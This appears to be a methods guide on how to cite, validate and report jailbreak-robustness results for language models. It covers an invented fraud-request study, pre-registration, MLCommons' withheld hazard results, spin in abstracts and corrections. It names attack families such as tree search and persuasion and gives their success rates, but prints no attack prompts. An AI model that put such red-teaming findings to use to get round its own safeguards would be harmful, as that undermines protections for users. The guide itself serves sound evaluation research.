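A sound citation would read, "OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol."

The new sentence names the tester, the date, the subject of the tests and the older model. It also replaces "blocks" with OpenAI's word, "refuses", because "blocks" suggests that a filter stopped the request. A writer who uses the figure to support a claim about progress should add that OpenAI's static jailbreak prompts targeted earlier models. In the system card, OpenAI makes that point about a test that includes cybersecurity. The 91.5% may come from the same test, but a paper should not say so unless OpenAI's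 documents link the two.

The second poor citation takes its numbers from the abstract of the Anthropic study: "Fable 5.1 is slightly more robust than Opus 4.8, with 1,282 successful jailbreaks compared with 1,315."

Here the two models are in the wrong order because the total for Opus 4.8 covers four families of attack, while Fable 5.1 faced only two. The author warns about this in the limitations, so someone who reads only the abstract will miss it. A sound version would be: "In the revised version of an independent study, tree search and persuasion succeeded in 902 of 15,652 attempts against Opus 4.8 (5.76%) and 1,282 of 15,652 against Fable 5.1 (8.19%). The tests of Fable 5.1 used a newer attacker model."

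This version restricts the comparison to the attacks that both models faced and gives the denominator. It keeps the caveat about the attacker because the attacker could account for some of the difference. The reference list entry should give the author's name, the version number and its date.

The third poor citation joins two studies: "The success rate of jailbreaks against Claude models has fallen from 23.2% to 2.7%."

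The 23.2% is the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 13 attacks on 200 goals in the survey by Xu and colleagues. The 2.7% is the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5 in the study just mentioned, which used two attacks on 7,826 goals and a different panel of judges. The difference between the two figures reflects the change in tests as well as any change in the models. The writer also ignored Fable 5's successor, whose rate in the same study was three times as high.

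These two figures can't show a measured improvement, however the sentence is worded. A paper that needs a measured improvement should cite a comparison from within a single study: "On the same goals and with the same two attacks, the success rate by attempt was 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5, but 8.19% for the later Fable 5.1, which faced a newer attacker model." This sentence covers a shorter period than the original was meant to, and it no longer describes a steady decline.

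## How should results that are only partly validated be presented?

Authors often publish a comparison of two models after checking only some parts of it. If they wait until they have finished every check, the models may be out of date. They can instead publish early, show which parts they have checked, and claim only as much as those checks support.

### Six links in a result

A claim that a new model is harder to jailbreak depends on six conditions. The goals must be harmful, the judge's verdicts must agree with people's, the attacks must have run as intended, and the sample must be large enough. The result should also hold with other thresholds and random seeds, and another team should be able to reproduce it.

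In this invented study, a team writes one persuasive version of each of 400 fraud requests and sends all 400 to both an older and a newer model. The judge counts 80 successes against the older model (20%) and 48 against the newer one (12%).

| Link | What the team knows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are harmful | Two reviewers read all 400 and agreed that each breaks the developer's usage policy | Holds |
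| Judge agrees with people | On the older model's answers, the judge caught 90% of real successes and raised no false alarms; nobody has labelled the newer model's answers | Not checked for the newer model |
| Attacks ran as intended | Logs show complete prompts, the right model versions and no missing replies | Holds |
| Sample is large enough | 40 goals succeeded only against the older model and 8 only against the newer one; the 95% interval for the improvement is 4.7 to 11.3 points | Holds |
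| Result survives other thresholds and seeds | The newer model did better at all three thresholds and with all five seeds | Holds |
| Someone else reproduced it | Nobody outside the team has tried | Not attempted |

The team might want to write, "The new model is 40% harder to jailbreak." But it ran only one attack, on one kind of request. It also can't yet say that the attack worked less often, because the judge may be missing more of the newer model's harmful answers. The strongest sentence that the table supports is:

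"In our test of one persuasion attack on 400 fraud requests, an automated judge counted 80 successes against the older model and 48 against the newer one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but we have not checked the judge on the newer model's answers, and nobody has repeated the test."

The team can make this more useful by calculating how many successes the judge would have to miss against the newer model to explain the whole difference. If the judge caught 90% of the successes against the older model, the true rate was about 22%. For the newer model to have the same true rate, the judge would have to catch only 54% of the successes against it. Readers can then consider whether a drop from 90% to 54% is plausible, and the team can check for one by labelling some of the newer model's answers.

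A status table should distinguish failed checks from checks that nobody has done. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, marks each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure.

Testers can easily overlook whether an attack reached the model intact, because one that didn't looks just like one the model resisted. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of speech transcription that found no effect, includes an audit to confirm that the change under test had taken place. Jailbreak testers can do the same by reading a sample of the prompts as the model received them.

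### Existence, direction, magnitude and cause

Some claims need more evidence than others, and a paper can support one without supporting the next.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "The new model can be jailbroken on a fraud request" | One harmful answer that people have confirmed, and a record of how the testers obtained it |
| Direction | "The attack succeeds less often on the new model" | A matched comparison, a judge checked on both models, and a difference too large to attribute to chance |
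| Magnitude | "The rate fell by 8 points" | All of the above, plus precise error rates for the judge and a similar result at other reasonable settings |
| Cause | "Better safety training reduced the rate" | An experiment that changes the safety training and nothing else |

In the invented study, the newer model might do better at every threshold, by 5 to 10 points depending on the threshold. With a validated judge, that would support the claim that the newer model is more robust, but not an exact figure for the improvement. To show that the new safety training caused the improvement, the developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it. Outsiders can't show this by comparing two releases, because releases usually differ in many ways.

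### Planned and exploratory findings

Suppose the invented team looks through its results and notices that the newer model improved most on requests about fake charities. This is an exploratory finding, because the team formed the hypothesis after seeing the data. For a planned finding, the team would have chosen both the question and the method in advance.

Both findings could have the same p-value, but the exploratory one is more likely to be a fluke, because the team would have noticed whichever kind of fraud stood out. As *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out, presenting an exploratory finding as if it had been planned makes readers overconfident, even if nobody meant to mislead them. The team should label the charity result as exploratory and test it on new requests.

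Pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a time-stamped plan before they collect the data, lets readers check which findings were planned. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template that covers exact model versions, full prompts, the judge's instructions and the treatment of refusals. Researchers also disclose how many versions they tried in pilot tests.

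To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of settings to simulate tests of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who chose the settings after seeing the results could report either.

Testers usually write the standard for a successful jailbreak in ordinary language, so it is equally easy to change after an inconvenient result, for example from "gives usable help" to "gives some help". *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registers its criteria before the main run to guard against such changes.

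One objection to pre-registration is that experiments on language models are cheap enough for anyone to rerun. Vaccaro replies that the low cost also makes it easy to try many versions and report only one. Rerunning the published version would not reveal the others. A dishonest team could still explore first and then register whatever worked, so pre-registration relies partly on teams honestly disclosing their pilot tests.

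Comparisons between generations allow a stronger safeguard. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the method before the next model exists, so that nobody can tune it to that model. They used language models to label data that lacked the effect of interest, and recorded a false finding whenever a rate passed a fixed threshold. When they applied the same settings to the next model, the false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. Someone registering on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model.

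Checking a result on another model may protect mostly against luck. On the second task, 140 of the 184 valid results in the published table (76%) were below the threshold. If results on successive models were unrelated, about 76% of false findings would therefore be expected to disappear, which is close to the 73% that did. A bias that all the models share could survive the change of model.

A jailbreak team could register its goals, attacks and judge before a new model is released. But attacks chosen because they worked well on the older model will tend to do worse on any retest. The team should therefore test both models after registration, using goals that weren't used to choose the attacks.

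*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) uses a strict rule that any recorded deviation from the registered plan makes every claim in the registered study "descriptive only", and one such deviation occurred. The rule prevents authors from deciding afterwards that an awkward change was harmless, but it also means that a trivial change can make all of a study's planned conclusions merely descriptive. Most teams would do better to list each deviation and estimate its effect.

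### Two studies that limit their own claims

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco defends the direction of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which faced a newer attacker model, but not its size. This position is sound for persuasion attacks, because the newer attacker would have to be almost fourteen times as effective to explain the whole gap among answered attempts, which is hard to believe when the two attacker models are similar. For tree search, an attacker about 24% more effective would be enough, so even the direction is uncertain.

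Franco gives the caveat about the change of attacker in the executive summary, methods and limitations, but not in the abstract, which ranks the three models. The study also describes Fable 5.1 as 13.8 times worse than Fable 5 under persuasion, which is too precise given that Franco considers the size of the difference uncertain.

The judges' verdicts have been only partly checked. Franco read a small random sample of the persuasion jailbreaks against Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed as successful. About a fifth of the confirmed answers began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied the harmful content anyway. This supports the claim that such jailbreaks exist. It is weaker support for the comparison among the three models, because nobody has audited answers from all three on a larger scale.

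In a passage headed "What we claim and what we do not", Mitra's Gemma study acknowledges that four data points can't distinguish a U-shaped curve from noise. The passage claims only that Gemma 3 did significantly worse than Gemma 2, with support from the transferred attacks, but the abstract goes further.

| Abstract | Rest of the paper |
|---|---|
| Safety alignment "does not improve monotonically across model generations" | The study covers one model family, and the findings may not generalise |
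| Gemma 3's rate is "significantly higher" than Gemma 2's and Gemma 4's | The difference from Gemma 4 is not statistically significant |
| The judge may be unreliable on copyright | The judge agreed poorly with a larger judge about harm in general |
| The patterns are "invisible to static benchmarks" | Plain HarmBench requests show the same fall, rise and fall |

The abstract could have said, "With all three seeds, attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2 (68.7% and 45.5% on average), according to a judge that often disagreed with a larger judge about harm."

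Mitra presents the cause better, offering the image-processing explanation only as a hypothesis in the discussion section. That section also lists alternatives, including that a more capable model gave the attack program more to find.

### When to withhold an uncertain result

Maple and colleagues publish an overall grade and resilience gap for each of the eight models in MLCommons' benchmark, along with results for each hazard averaged over all eight. They withhold the hazard-by-hazard results for individual models. MLCommons adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error.

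Version 1.0 can't meet this requirement because its judge returns only "unsafe" or "not unsafe", without a confidence score. Any margin of error would therefore cover sampling variation but not the judge's mistakes. Each hazard also has only 24 goals. If a model gave one unsafe answer to 24 plain requests, the exact 95% interval for its unsafe rate would run from 0.1% to 21%.

With so few goals, a ranking could easily be wrong. Suppose all eight models have a true unsafe rate of 10% for one hazard, and their results are independent. There is about a 50% chance that at least one model will show a rate above 20%, and about the same chance that at least one will show no unsafe answers.

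Withholding each model's results can hide useful warnings. Under attack, the eight models' average unsafe rate for child sexual exploitation rose from 5.21% to 14.78%. One model may have done much worse, but an organisation choosing among them can't tell which. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that each model's results would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. Attackers can test the models themselves because the weights are public.

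If every number comes with the same long list of warnings, readers can't tell which warning could change the conclusion.

MLCommons replies that nobody can take back a published result. A false warning could lead users to replace a safer model with a more dangerous one. That risk is a good reason not to publish a ranking based on 24 goals. Judge error alone is a weaker reason, because MLCommons did publish each model's overall result, which came from the same judge.

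But if people confirm that a particular model gave a seriously harmful answer, MLCommons could warn the developer and the organisations affected without estimating how often this happens or giving a margin of error, because one confirmed case is enough to show that the model can give such an answer.

MLCommons expects to publish hazard results for individual models once it can measure them well enough, except for indiscriminate weapons. For those, it expects to keep publishing only averages, because the worst possible harm is catastrophic and attackers lack specialised knowledge. More data would not remove that concern, so authors who withhold a result should state whether the reason is uncertainty or the risk of misuse.

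### How wording changes readers' conclusions

Medical researchers call a distorted presentation of study results "spin". *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 trials whose main result was not statistically significant and found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Some abstracts emphasised a significant secondary outcome or subgroup instead of the main result. A jailbreak paper would do the same if it led with the one category that improved when the overall jailbreak rate had not changed.

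*Moderate to high levels of spin in studies* lists other forms of spin, including claiming that two treatments are equivalent when the confidence interval is wide. Claiming "no regression" without support is the same mistake.

Spin can affect expert readers. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which Boutron and colleagues asked clinical oncology researchers to rate abstracts. When an abstract contained spin, the researchers rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35) and the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. They seem to have noticed a weakness without discounting the claimed benefit enough.

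The interval nearly reaches zero, so the effect may be small. Only two of the 35 reports in the review examined how spin affects readers, so the evidence that spin is common is stronger than the evidence about how much it misleads them. Readers of jailbreak papers may also react differently.

Spin in an abstract may spread to press releases and news coverage. *Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* cites a study that found spin in abstract conclusions was associated with spin in both.

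Authors should put any caveat that could change the conclusion in the abstract, next to the result. It should also appear in the table, because people often copy tables without the surrounding text. Franco's main table does this well. It marks the attacks that were not run and the one that was incomplete, and has a separate row for the attacks run on all three models. The limitations section can then explain the details.

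A caveat is more useful if it includes an estimate of how much the result could change. Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the models they tested had also helped generate an attack, so they calculated the largest possible effect of removing that attack. It supplied about one eleventh of the attacked responses, so removing it could lower a model's unsafe rate under attack, R, by at most (1 − R)/10. For a rate of 30%, this is 7 percentage points.

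They report that this would not change the model's grade. But they had also used the same model to choose the settings for the attacks in general, and the bound doesn't cover any advantage the other attacks gained from that choice.

### Correcting a published claim

Suppose the invented team later labels the newer model's answers and finds that the judge caught only 60% of real successes and raised no false alarms. The 48 counted successes become an estimated 80, or 20% of the goals. The older model's 80 become about 89, or 22%. The improvement shrinks from 8 points to about 2, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The team could publish this notice:

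"Correction: We reported that the attack success rate fell from 20% to 12%. We have since found that the judge missed more successes against the newer model. The judge's original counts have not changed, but the corrected rates are about 22% and 20%, and our data do not establish an improvement."

The notice should be dated and appear at the top of the paper, and the old version should remain available so readers can trace earlier citations. The team also has to correct the abstract, any launch post, and every sentence that relied on the old figures. Such sentences are easy to miss, as Franco's remaining reference to a gap of "exactly zero" shows. Where possible, the team should also notify people who have cited the result.

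Adding a newer model to a comparison is an update, not a correction. If the original comparison was sound, it remains true of the models and versions the team tested.

### Checking results without releasing the attacks

Teams that keep their attack prompts private still need to let others check the results. Maple and colleagues suggest confidential appendices, secure stores of evidence, third-party verification and time-stamped submissions. So far, a member organisation has reviewed MLCommons' attack implementations, which is a useful check but not an independent replication.

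A team can also publish the verdict for each goal under an ID number, without the request or the answer, so that readers can repeat the statistical tests. For the private files, the team can publish a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A reviewer who later receives the prompts can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* uses hashes this way to commit to its analysis code in advance.

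Reviewers need the model's complete answers, not just the openings, and should state which parts of the evaluation they checked. Someone who has read only the attack prompts can't tell whether the judge scored the answers correctly.
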